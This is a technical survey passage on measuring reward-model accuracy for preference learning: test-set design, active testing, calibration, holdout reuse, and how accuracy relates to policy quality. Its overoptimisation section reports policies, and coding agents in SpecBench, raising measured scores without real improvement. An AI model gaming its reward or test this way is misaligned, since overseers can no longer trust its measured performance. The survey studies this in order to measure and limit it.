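In *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), annotators with doctorates initially agreed 63% of the time. If that is the chance that two of them agree on a pair, no reward model could match a single annotator more than 76% of the time. Discussion raised agreement to about 85%, but the formula doesn't apply to answers given after discussion, because they are no longer independent. In *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), clearer instructions raised the rate at which annotators did not contradict each other from 63% to 75%.

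*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates disagreement caused by mistakes or unclear guidelines from disagreement that comes from people's beliefs and experiences. A team can reduce the first kind but should record the second. Deleting disputed pairs from the test set would raise measured accuracy only by making the test easier. By contrast, *DeepResearch RewardBench* is deliberately harder than a random sample because it leaves out pairs whose quality scores differ by more than 10 points out of 100.

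### A reserved random sample

The simplest solution is to draw pairs at random from the target distribution, have annotators answer them, and never train on the answers. The estimate is the share of pairs on which the model and the annotator agree. For n independent pairs and a true accuracy of a, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96√(a(1 − a)/n). A margin of 3 points at 88% accuracy requires

n = 1.96² × 0.88 × 0.12 / 0.03² ≈ 451

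A margin of 1 point would take about 4,060 answers. If several pairs share a prompt, their results are probably correlated, and the team needs more answers.

Kottke and colleagues consider reserving labels counterproductive, since active learning is meant to save them. *Active Learning for Skewed Data Sets* (2020) calls the split of a labelling budget between training and validation an open question. A large project can spare 450 answers, which are about 2% of the 20,000 that Asghari and colleagues' active method needed. But 450 is more than the 400 comparisons on which Das and colleagues trained their film-review reward model.

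A random sample also contains few pairs of any rare kind. Among 450 pairs, about 90 are hard, so the margin of error for accuracy on hard pairs is 10 points. If the team can recognise hard pairs in advance, it can sample easy and hard pairs separately and weight the results by their known shares, 80% and 20%. The most precise division, called Neyman allocation, gives each group a number of answers proportional to its size times the standard deviation of its errors. Here 36% of the answers go to hard pairs, and 317 answers in total are enough for a margin of 3 points on overall accuracy.

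### Weighting the selected answers

A team that logged its selection probabilities can also correct the answers it already has. Let π be the probability with which the algorithm selected a query, π* its probability under the target distribution, and e equal to 1 if the reward model was wrong and 0 otherwise. The weighted error rate is

(1/n) Σᵢ (π*ᵢ/πᵢ) eᵢ

With the proportions reversed, an easy pair gets a weight of 4 and a hard pair a weight of 0.25. The expected result is 0.2 × 4 × 5% + 0.8 × 0.25 × 40% = 12%, which is correct. But a margin of 3 points now requires about 710 answers, because each of the few easy pairs has such a large weight.

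The weights correct only for selection, so the model must not have trained on these answers. Farquhar and colleagues found that selection bias can partly offset overfitting in training, but a held-out test has no overfitting to offset. Weighting can also fail in small samples. Kottke and colleagues tried it with at most 50 labels, and it did not correct the bias from selecting hard examples.

Test weights, like training weights, can't correct for a rule that always takes the top-ranked query. Farquhar and colleagues show that the weighted estimate then omits the contribution of any pairs the rule never selects. Suppose the rule never selects easy pairs. The weighted error rate is 0.2 × 40% = 8%, which suggests an accuracy of 92%, but applying the same weights to correct answers gives an accuracy of 0.2 × 60% = 12%. The true accuracy is 88%, which we can't estimate from answers about hard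 pairs alone.

Adding some uniform draws from the target distribution solves this problem and can also supply an ordinary random test set, which needs no weights. If a tenth of all queries are uniform draws, 4,500 queries will include about 450 that the team can hold out for testing.

### Choosing test pairs actively

*Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) selects test examples by how informative they are. It assumes a fixed model and a large pool of unlabelled examples from the target distribution. The same procedure could be applied to a reward model.

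1. Train a surrogate, a separate model that predicts the annotators' answers.
2. Use it to estimate the reward model's expected loss on every pair in the pool.
3. Draw a pair with a probability that increases with this loss but never falls below a fixed minimum.
4. Obtain the answer, update the surrogate if that is affordable, and repeat from step 2.
5. Average the observed losses, using the pool weights of Farquhar and colleagues.

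The estimate is unbiased even if the surrogate is poor, although its variance may then be high. In image classification, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on simpler datasets and about half as many on a harder one. The surrogate should differ from the model under test, because a model's own uncertainty doesn't reveal its confident mistakes. In one experiment by Kossen and colleagues, choosing test images by the network's own uncertainty worked less well than random sampling.

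The best queries for testing differ from the best queries for training. Active learning often avoids pairs where either answer is about equally likely, since collecting more answers wouldn't make them predictable. These pairs still contribute to the test loss, so active testing has to include them.

Randomness in human answers also changes the best sampling rule. Kossen and colleagues sample in proportion to the expected loss. In the example with easy and hard pairs, this assigns two thirds of the answers to hard pairs, but a margin of 3 points still takes 451 answers, as many as random sampling. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the square root of the expected squared loss. This rule assigns 41% of the answers to hard pairs and reaches the same margin with 337 answers.

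Results for language models are mixed. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) tested models with up to 70 billion parameters on text classification. Their surrogate was a language model with a few labelled examples in its prompt, and they never updated it. The estimation error was typically 25% to 50% lower than with random sampling, even when the surrogate was ten times smaller than the model under test. The method did badly on one combination of model and dataset, which they traced to many wrong labels in the dataset. Probably, a wrong label on an easy example produces a large loss, and that loss gets a large weight because the example had a low probability of being selected. Preference data contain many surprising answers, so this is a serious concern for reward models.

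*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies models that write out their answers. For these models, the same weights did no better than random sampling on any of four benchmarks. Zeli Liu and colleagues instead divided the pool into five groups, according to how much a smaller model's answers varied, and sampled at random within each group. This saved 22.9% of the labels on average. Under their settings, any group's sampling rate is at most about 1.67 times any other's, so no single answer can dominate the estimate. The benchmarks had verifiable answers, and the method is untested on human preferences.

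### Combining predictions with answers

A team can also predict the reward model's errors on a large pool and use human answers to correct the predictions. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, provide an estimator for this. Let êᵢ be the predicted value of eᵢ for each of N pairs. The team asks about pair i with probability πᵢ and sets ξᵢ to 1 if it asked and 0 if it didn't. The estimated error rate is

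(1/N) Σᵢ [ êᵢ + (ξᵢ/πᵢ)(eᵢ − êᵢ) ]

Suppose the predicted error rate is 5% for every pair, but the true error rate is 12%. The predictions contribute 5 points and the corrections contribute 7 on average, so the estimate remains unbiased. Better predictions make the corrections smaller and the estimate more precise. The best sampling probability πᵢ is proportional to the typical size of the prediction error eᵢ − êᵢ. Since a team can only estimate this size, Zrnic and Candès mix in uniform sampling to avoid very small probabilities.

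They report needing over 80% fewer labels in one application than with random sampling without predictions. In the running example, the reduction can't exceed about 30%, even with ideal predictions and a huge pool, because no predictor can remove the randomness in human answers.

The predictor can improve as the answers come in. Each term in the sum still has the same expected value given the past, so a martingale limit theorem gives a valid large-sample interval if the predictor and the sampling rule converge. But the reward model under test has to stay fixed, because if it changes, the terms estimate the error rates of different models.

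Ashouritaklimi and colleagues combine this idea with active testing. A cheap labeller, which for preferences could be an AI judge, labels every pair in the pool. Their estimator centres the loss under these cheap labels at zero, then subtracts λ times the centred loss. If the two losses vary by similar amounts, λ = 1 reduces the variance when the correlation between the corresponding estimates is above one half and increases it when the correlation is lower. Their experiments used images and tables of numerical data.

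The table compares the methods in the running example, for a margin of 3 points.

| Method | Hard pairs among the answers | Answers needed | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved random sample | 20% | 451 | random draws from the target distribution |
| Weighted training queries | 80% | 707 | logged, positive probabilities and held-out answers |
| Active testing, square-root rule | 41% | 337 | a good surrogate and a fixed reward model |
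| Neyman allocation | 36% | 317 | groups known in advance |
| Active statistical inference | 36% | 317 | accurate error predictions for a large pool |

The last three rows assume that the team knows each group's error rate, so real savings would be smaller. Saving at most 134 answers is probably not worth the effort for most teams, especially since a random sample suits every later reward model and every measure equally well. The active methods are more useful when each answer requires an expensive expert.

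Active surrogate estimation can still be used when selection is deterministic, because it needs no selection probabilities. It averages the surrogate's predicted losses over the whole pool, so any error in the surrogate goes directly into the estimate, as Ashouritaklimi and colleagues point out.

### Scoring each batch before training on it

Every new batch can also serve as test data, because the current model hasn't been trained on its answers yet. The team records how well the model predicts those answers and then trains the model on them. Researchers call this prequential or test-then-train evaluation, and *Active learning for data streams* (2023) lists it alongside fixed test sets as a standard way to evaluate online active learning.

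Testing the reward model on each new batch before training on it avoids overfitting but not selection bias. The average over all batches includes the scores of earlier models, each tested on the queries selected at the time. Those models were worse than the current one, which is why *Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams* (2022) calls the method more pessimistic than a separate test set. Averaging only recent batches reduces the influence of the early models, but the queries still don't represent the target distribution. Under uncertainty sampling, every selected pair has a predicted probability near 50%, so a well-calibrated reward model will be right about half the time on every batch, however accurate it becomes on the target distribution.

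The same caution applies to tuning. *Large-scale linear hypothesis testing for high-dimensional online M-estimation* (2026) compares regularisation strengths on each incoming batch before fitting to that batch. With actively selected batches, this comparison would favour the strength that works best on the selected queries, unless the team weights those queries.

If the batches include some uniform draws, the answers to those queries estimate accuracy on the target distribution. But with 10% uniform draws and batches of 64, it takes about 70 batches to collect 450 of them, and by then about 70 different models have each scored only a few. The method is more useful for detecting problems. If the model's predicted probabilities imply 70% accuracy on a batch and its actual accuracy is only 55%, either those probabilities are wrong for these queries or the annotators' standards have changed.

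### Using one test set many times

Teams often evaluate the model on the same test set after every round, then use the results to decide when to stop or which settings to keep. Suppose 20 versions of a reward model all have a true accuracy of 88%, and a team tests them on 450 pairs. If their test errors were independent, the best version would score about 90.9% on average. Versions of one model make many of the same mistakes, so the best score would still be too high on average, but by a smaller amount.

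In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) show how large the effect can become. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples with random labels, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. They kept only features whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets. A classifier built from 500 of these features scored over 63% on the test set.

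For T models fixed in advance, *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives a sufficient test-set size of

ln(2T/δ) / (2ε²)

where ε is the margin and δ is the permitted chance that any estimate misses it. For 20 models, a margin of 3 points and δ = 0.05, this is about 3,700 pairs. (The formula allows for any accuracy, so it gives larger numbers than the calculation for 88%.) If later models depend on earlier test results, the formula no longer applies. A fresh test set for each of the 20 models would restore the guarantee, at a cost of about 74,000 pairs.

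Dwork and colleagues propose Thresholdout, a method for reusing one test set. It compares a model's training and test accuracy. If the two are close, the analyst sees only the training accuracy. Otherwise, the analyst sees the test accuracy with random noise added. This reveals very little about the test set unless the analyst overfits often. But with the constants in the theorem, a margin of 3 points for 20 models requires more than 12 million test examples, even with the smallest permitted allowance for overfitting. Dwork and colleagues do not intend those constants for practical use, and they chose less strict settings in their experiment.

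Active collection creates another difficulty for Thresholdout. Training accuracy may be 67% and test accuracy 88% just because the queries differ, and the method would treat that gap as overfitting every time. The theorem allows other reference values, so a team could replace the training accuracy with the accuracy on a second random sample. It is simpler to use one random sample for stopping and tuning and keep another untouched until all decisions are final.

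### When the policy changes

Even an untouched test set becomes outdated if the target distribution is the responses of the latest policy. Suppose further training makes the responses more alike, so that half of all new pairs are hard. The same reward model then has an accuracy of 77.5% on the new pairs but still 88% on the old test set. Ackermann and colleagues point out that training on more answers about the old responses may not help, because the model may be misspecified.

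Data from another source can't replace new pairs. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) compares preference datasets that are meant to measure the same quality and finds large differences in the length and source of the responses and in the instructions to annotators. Improvements on one dataset may not carry over to another, and because these differences vary together, the comparison can't identify which one is responsible.

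Rewards are easy to check when correct answers are known. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) scored all 25,600 responses that a policy produced during training and compared the rewards with an answer key. The average reward stayed between 0.04 and 0.06 below the true accuracy for all 100 training steps, so the policy had not learned to exploit the reward. Preferences have no answer key, so each check needs new human answers. A small sample can still detect a large change. With 100 new pairs, the margin of error at 77.5% accuracy is about 8 points, which is small enough to notice a fall from 88%. The old test set is still worth keeping because it can show whether the reward model now gets comparisons wrong that it used to get right.

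### Accuracy, log loss and calibration

Accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the preferred response has the higher reward, regardless of the size of the difference. Log loss is the average negative log-likelihood of the test answers, so it penalises confident mistakes heavily. A model is calibrated if, among pairs for which it predicts a 70% preference, 70% of the answers go that way, and likewise for other probabilities. To measure calibration error, one groups pairs by predicted probability, takes the absolute gap between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each group, and averages these gaps weighted by group size.

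The three reward models below give the higher reward to the same response in every pair, so they have the same accuracy even though they differ in other ways.

| Predicted chance of being right (easy, hard) | Accuracy | Log loss | Calibration error, target | Calibration error, selected data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95%, 60% | 88% | 0.293 | 0 | 0 |
| 88%, 88% | 88% | 0.367 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 99%, 99% | 88% | 0.561 | 0.11 | 0.32 |

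The model in the second row is perfectly calibrated on the target distribution, but only because its underconfidence on easy pairs cancels its overconfidence on hard ones. Selection changes the mix of easy and hard pairs, so these errors no longer cancel. The model in the first row is calibrated within each group, so it stays calibrated whatever the mix. Poor calibration on selected queries therefore reveals a real fault in the model, but good calibration on them doesn't guarantee good calibration elsewhere.

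Accuracy is enough if the team needs only a ranking. Active collection also needs accurate probabilities, because criteria such as D-optimality use them. The model in the third row would give a hard pair's answer a value of 0.99 × 0.01, about 24 times too low. Dividing its reward differences by 2.3 would turn it into the model in the second row without changing any ranking. Log loss is the best single number for comparing such models, because it is lowered both by better calibration and by a better ability to tell easy pairs from hard ones.

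In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) measured the calibration of reward models on RewardBench 2, where a model must pick the best of four responses. Better-calibrated models usually scored higher, but the correlation was weakest for mathematics and precise instructions, possibly because a small mistake there can make a whole response wrong. Thies and colleagues also prove that a model can be calibrated on every pair and still give wrong probabilities for complete rankings. If a policy will choose among many responses, a test on pairs alone may miss such errors.

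Measuring calibration error also requires a larger test set than measuring accuracy does. Suppose a team sorts 450 pairs into ten equal groups, and the predictions are spread evenly between 50% and 100%. Even a perfectly calibrated model would show a calibration error of about 5 points by chance.

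## How should collection and update methods be compared?

Developers use a reward model either to pick the best of several responses (best-of-n sampling) or to train a policy. A comparison of collection and update methods should therefore measure the quality of the resulting responses. A reward model's accuracy is easier to measure, but the more accurate of two reward models can lead to worse responses.

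### Higher accuracy, worse choices

Suppose a prompt has six candidate responses with true rewards of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. Reward model A puts the third-best response first and ranks the others correctly, so it gets two of the fifteen pairs wrong and has an accuracy of 87%. Reward model B ranks the two best responses correctly but reverses the order of the other four. It gets six pairs wrong, for an accuracy of 60%.

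The table gives the average true reward of the chosen response when a developer draws some of the six responses at random and picks the one with the highest estimated reward.

| Candidates drawn | Perfect model | Model A (87%) | Model B (60%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 3.67 | 3.47 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 4.25 | 3.70 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 4.60 | 3.60 | 4.40 |
| 6 | 5.00 | 3.00 | 5.00 |

Model A does better with two candidates but much worse with four or more, because a larger draw is more likely to include the response it overrates, and all of its errors involve the best candidates. Collection rules also leave errors in different places, so ranking them by accuracy can give the wrong order.

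### How well accuracy predicts the result

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on the same comparisons, flipping a different share of the labels for each. They treated each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect copies, which gave 90 cases. In each case they calculated what fraction of the possible improvement a policy achieved:

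(reward after training on the copy − initial reward) / (reward after training on the true reward − initial reward)

All three rewards in the formula are true rewards. The rank correlation between accuracy and this fraction was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Even so, copies with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies.

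The choice of test pairs also affected how well accuracy predicted the result. The most predictive pairs compared a high-ranked response with a middling one for PPO, and a middling response with a poor one for best-of-n sampling. Wen and colleagues think this is because PPO pushes the policy further towards high rewards, so errors among the best responses do more damage. Calibration error had correlations of only 0.17 and 0.06 with the result, so it can't replace a test of the policy.

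Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark of 1,865 prompts on which a reward model must usually find the one correct response among four. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with best-of-16 sampling results on seven other tests. They also trained policies with PPO against 17 of the models. The lowest-scoring models gave worse policies, but models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 gave about equally good ones. Some of the top scorers gave worse policies than these because they were built on a different base model from the policy or had learned from different kinds of prompts.

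The scores that Melikidze and colleagues report for different selection rules fall inside this flat range, so the differences between these rules may matter for best-of-n sampling but not for a policy trained with PPO. On the older RewardBench, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) even found a negative correlation between the scores of the top models and the results of RLHF.

### Rewards that barely differ

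One reason accuracy can fail to predict the result of policy training is that it ignores the size of reward differences. Policy training raises the probability of responses whose reward is above the policy's current average. If a reward model gives nearly the same reward to every response the policy is likely to write, training makes little progress, even if the ranking is perfect. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this with the reward variance

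½ × average of (r(y) − r(y′))²

where y and y′ are independent responses from the policy to the same prompt. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least like the variance to the power −1/3. A thousandfold drop in variance therefore raises this minimum time tenfold.

In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and stored responses from UltraFeedback. They made a sixth by shrinking the differences in the true reward without changing any ranking, and put all six on a common scale. After one pass of policy training, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward. Accuracy had a correlation of −0.51 with that gain when measured on stored pairs and −0.28 when measured on pairs from the policy.

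The negative figures come partly from the sixth model, which has perfect accuracy and low variance by construction. Accuracy on the policy's own responses ranks the five trained models in exactly the same order as variance does, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two mattered. Accuracy on stored pairs ranks them in nearly the opposite order. Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from testing on responses from the policy being trained, but all their reward models were trained on the same pairs. Different collection rules produce different training pairs, so comparing them is closer to what Razin and colleagues studied, and some of the test pairs should come from the policy.

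### Errors that help

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that some errors in the reward speed up training. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.001, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 0.1, and all others have a reward of −1. The average reward is then −0.82. In their simplest model, the score that determines a response's probability grows at a rate equal to

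probability × (reward − average reward)

This is 0.16 for the mediocre response and 0.0018 for the best one, so the policy first concentrates on the mediocre response and may stay there for a long time. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre response −1 prevents the policy from concentrating on it first.

They therefore tried a version of accuracy that doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if the rejected response scores below the policy's average. They tested it with 13 reward models and four language models of one to three billion parameters. It usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and were sometimes negative. With only 13 reward models, a correlation of 0.4 has a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 0.8, so the experiment can't rule out a moderately strong relationship.

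### Overoptimisation

In the six-response example, as the number of candidates grows, the true reward of model A's choice rises to 3.70 and then falls to 3.00, while the reward that model A assigns to its choice keeps rising. Researchers call this overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) was the first paper to measure it systematically. In its experiments, a reward model with six billion parameters replaced human annotators and defined the true reward. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from its labels, and policies then optimised the smaller models' rewards.

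They measured how far a policy had moved from its starting point by d, the square root of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two. The true reward closely followed

- d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β depend on the reward model and its training data. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β). With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the peak is at d = 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 responses. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data for up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

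Two main causes of overoptimisation have been suggested. The first is that some of the estimated reward is noise, so picking the maximum selects for noise. The second is that the policy moves towards responses unlike any in the training data, where the reward model is less reliable. In experiments, training the reward model on more preference comparisons raised the true reward and reduced overoptimisation, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were hardly better than chance. A study of methods that train the whole network may therefore find no difference between them if it stops collecting data below such a threshold.

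Collecting new comparisons from the latest policy should help with the second cause. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues predict that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds raises the final true reward by βd log k. Wolf and colleagues later tested repeated rounds and found that overoptimisation generally decreased with each round. A little overoptimisation remained after four rounds under every method they tried, and most methods improved little after the third round.

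Later work has found overoptimisation in other settings too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. *R-Align* (2026) trained the same policy against two reward models with similar benchmark accuracy. The estimated reward rose steadily in both runs, but on other tests one policy kept improving and the second collapsed. In *SpecBench* (2026), which tests coding agents, the measured score rose without any real improvement in 73.8% of evaluations on one set of tasks and 46.8% on another. The gap between measured and real performance widened as the agents took more steps. However, overoptimisation doesn't always appear within a given training budget. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* found none in a run on problems with checkable answers.

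Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive how the achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons M. They model true rewards as independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which a fraction p is relevant to a given prompt, and the largest of 2pM normal draws is on average at most about σ√(2 log(2pM)) above the mean. A separate argument limits the gain to σ√(2K) if the policy's KL divergence from its starting point is at most K. Together these give

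gain ≤ σ √( 2 min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

A team should therefore increase how far the policy can move only in line with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M. In experiments with up to 300,000 simulated answers, the peak true reward grew roughly like √(log M). A log M curve fitted almost as well, and √M and M fitted much worse.

If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 20,000 to 200,000 answers would raise it by only 11%. So a method that needs a tenth as many answers as its rival may produce only slightly better responses when both have the same number. A study should report both the difference in answers needed and the difference in response quality, since either one alone can mislead. The theory assumes that nobody uses information about the rewards to choose the pairs, and Aouad and colleagues leave adaptive collection to future work.

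### Separating the update rule from the queries

When a team replaces a full refit with an incremental update, the estimates change, and with active selection the later queries change too. An experiment can separate these effects by combining two selection rules, random and active, with four update rules:

- a full refit from the original pretrained weights
- a warm-started refit to all the data
- an incremental update
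- a fit to the latest batch alone

In the first stage, a replay, the team records one random and one actively chosen sequence of queries with their answers, then trains a model with each of the four update rules on each sequence, using the same order and batches. Any difference in results on the same sequence must then come from the update rule. In the second stage, the model trained with each update rule guides its own active selection from the same pool of stored responses. A later run can draw responses from the latest policy, but then the update rule also affects which responses are available.

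Suppose the two stages give these accuracies, where the columns show which update rule guided the selection:

| Rule used for the final model | Queries chosen with full refits | Queries chosen with incremental updates |
|---|---|---|
| Full refit | 74% | 73% |
| Incremental | 72% | 70% |

The incremental method is 4 points worse overall than full refitting. It is 2 points worse on the queries chosen with full refits, and another 2 points worse on the queries it chose itself. A full refit to the incrementally chosen queries loses only 1 point (top right cell), so those queries are nearly as good. The team could therefore collect data with incremental updates and do a single full refit at the end, which would recover 3 of the 4 points in this example.

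### Fair conditions

All methods should use the same number of answers, including any used to tune their settings, and choose from the same number of candidate pairs. In the batch-size experiment of Shen and colleagues, smaller batches also meant a larger total pool of candidates, so batch size wasn't the only difference. Computation can't be equal in the main comparison, because incremental updates are meant to save it. The study should report how much computation each method uses, including the time spent generating and scoring candidates, and could add a second comparison at equal computation.

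Each method needs several runs with different random seeds. If the difference between two methods has a standard deviation of 1.5 points across seeds, the 95% margin of error for the average difference is 3.7 points with three seeds and 1.3 with eight. Using the same initial weights and prompt order for both methods within each seed usually reduces this variation.

The main result should be a curve of performance against the number of answers, because a method that leads early may stop improving later. At several points on the curve, the study should measure accuracy on a reserved random sample and the true reward from best-of-n sampling for several values of n. Training a policy takes more compute, so the study may have to do it at only two or three points. All policies should use the same training algorithm, because Gao and colleagues found that the same KL divergence represents very different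 amounts of optimisation in best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning.

The study must also decide in advance when policy training stops. Malik and colleagues report the best intermediate version of each policy, and Aouad and colleagues report the highest true reward over all values of n. These figures show the best result possible with a reward model, but a team that can't observe the true reward wouldn't know when to stop. Also reporting the result at a preset stopping point would reveal overoptimisation that the peak doesn't show.

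### Simulated annotators

Running all of these combinations with human annotators would be very expensive, so most studies simulate the annotators with a reward model or another language model. A simulator can answer any query a selection rule chooses. It can also give the same answer when two methods select the same query, which removes one source of chance differences. Researchers can also vary the simulated preferences. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) tested each selection method on 100 randomly generated true reward functions per task, with 60 comparisons for each, so the results didn't depend on a single set of preferences.

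But a simulator also has flaws. Suppose it overrates long responses, giving a reward of 2 to a long response whose true reward is 1, while correctly giving 1.5 to a short one. The more accurately a reward model learns the simulator's rewards, the more reliably it picks the long response. If the same simulator scores the final policies, the method that learns its rewards most accurately ranks highest, although people would prefer the short response. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out this second gap, between the labels and what people want.

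When the same judge labels the training pairs and scores the resulting policies, a policy can have a high win rate even though its general ability has fallen. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee et al., 2026) used one judge for both tasks to compare random and active selection in online DPO, scoring each policy against its starting point. With a weak judge, policies often won more than 90% of comparisons while their accuracy on general benchmarks fell by over 10 points. Active selection did not consistently improve win rate, and each cycle took about 20 times as long as with random selection.

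The benchmarks showed an advantage for active selection that the win rates didn't. In training for harmlessness with a two-billion-parameter model and the weak judge, random selection lowered benchmark accuracy by 12.4 points on average, with a standard deviation of 14.1 between runs, because some runs collapsed. Active selection lowered it by only 0.4 points. The advantage was much smaller for the other models. Oh and colleagues tested only one active rule, which chose prompts with varied responses and then the pairs with the largest predicted reward difference, so their result is weak evidence against other rules, such as D-optimality.

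A study can reduce the risk by using one simulator for the labels and another, built on a different base model, for the final judgement. Shang and colleagues repeated their experiments with a second true-reward model and with a GPT model as judge, and found similar trends. Tests of general ability can catch a collapse that both simulators miss. Finally, people should compare new responses from the best few policies. If two policies are equally good, about 385 independent comparisons between them give a margin of error of 5 percentage points.

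### How published studies compare

| Study | Selection rules | Update rules | Final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | random, active | gradient descent, one-pass | accuracy |
| Das and colleagues | random, active | one | accuracy and policy |
| Wolf and colleagues | random pairs from latest policy | refits to latest round, all rounds or a sample | policy, judged by the labelling model |
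| Melikidze and colleagues | random and several active rules | one, then a separate final fit | benchmark and policy |
| Oh and colleagues | random, active | one | win rate and general benchmarks |
| Asghari and colleagues | random, active | periodic refit, incremental, with other changes | policy, judged by the labelling model |

Of these studies, only Li and colleagues fully crossed selection rules with update rules. On Llama-3-8B, active selection helped the one-pass update 1.2 points more than it helped ordinary maximum likelihood. If the reported ± figures are standard errors, that difference has a standard error of 0.9 and is only weak evidence that the benefit of active selection depends on the update rule. Li and colleagues didn't train policies with the resulting reward models. Zhou and Bıyık crossed the two factors in small control tasks, but their update methods also differed in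 how they measured uncertainty.

Wolf and colleagues come closest to a fair test of what to do with old data. They restarted every reward model from the same weights, judged the final policies by true reward and used eight seeds for nearly every method. Melikidze and colleagues compared the collected datasets by fitting the same kind of reward model to each, which corresponds to the top row of the accuracy table above. Ash and Adams trained warm-started and new networks on the same data, but the data were images.

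None of these studies replays an actively chosen sequence of preference queries through all four update rules. A team that has saved its queries and answers in the order they were collected could do this without collecting new training labels.
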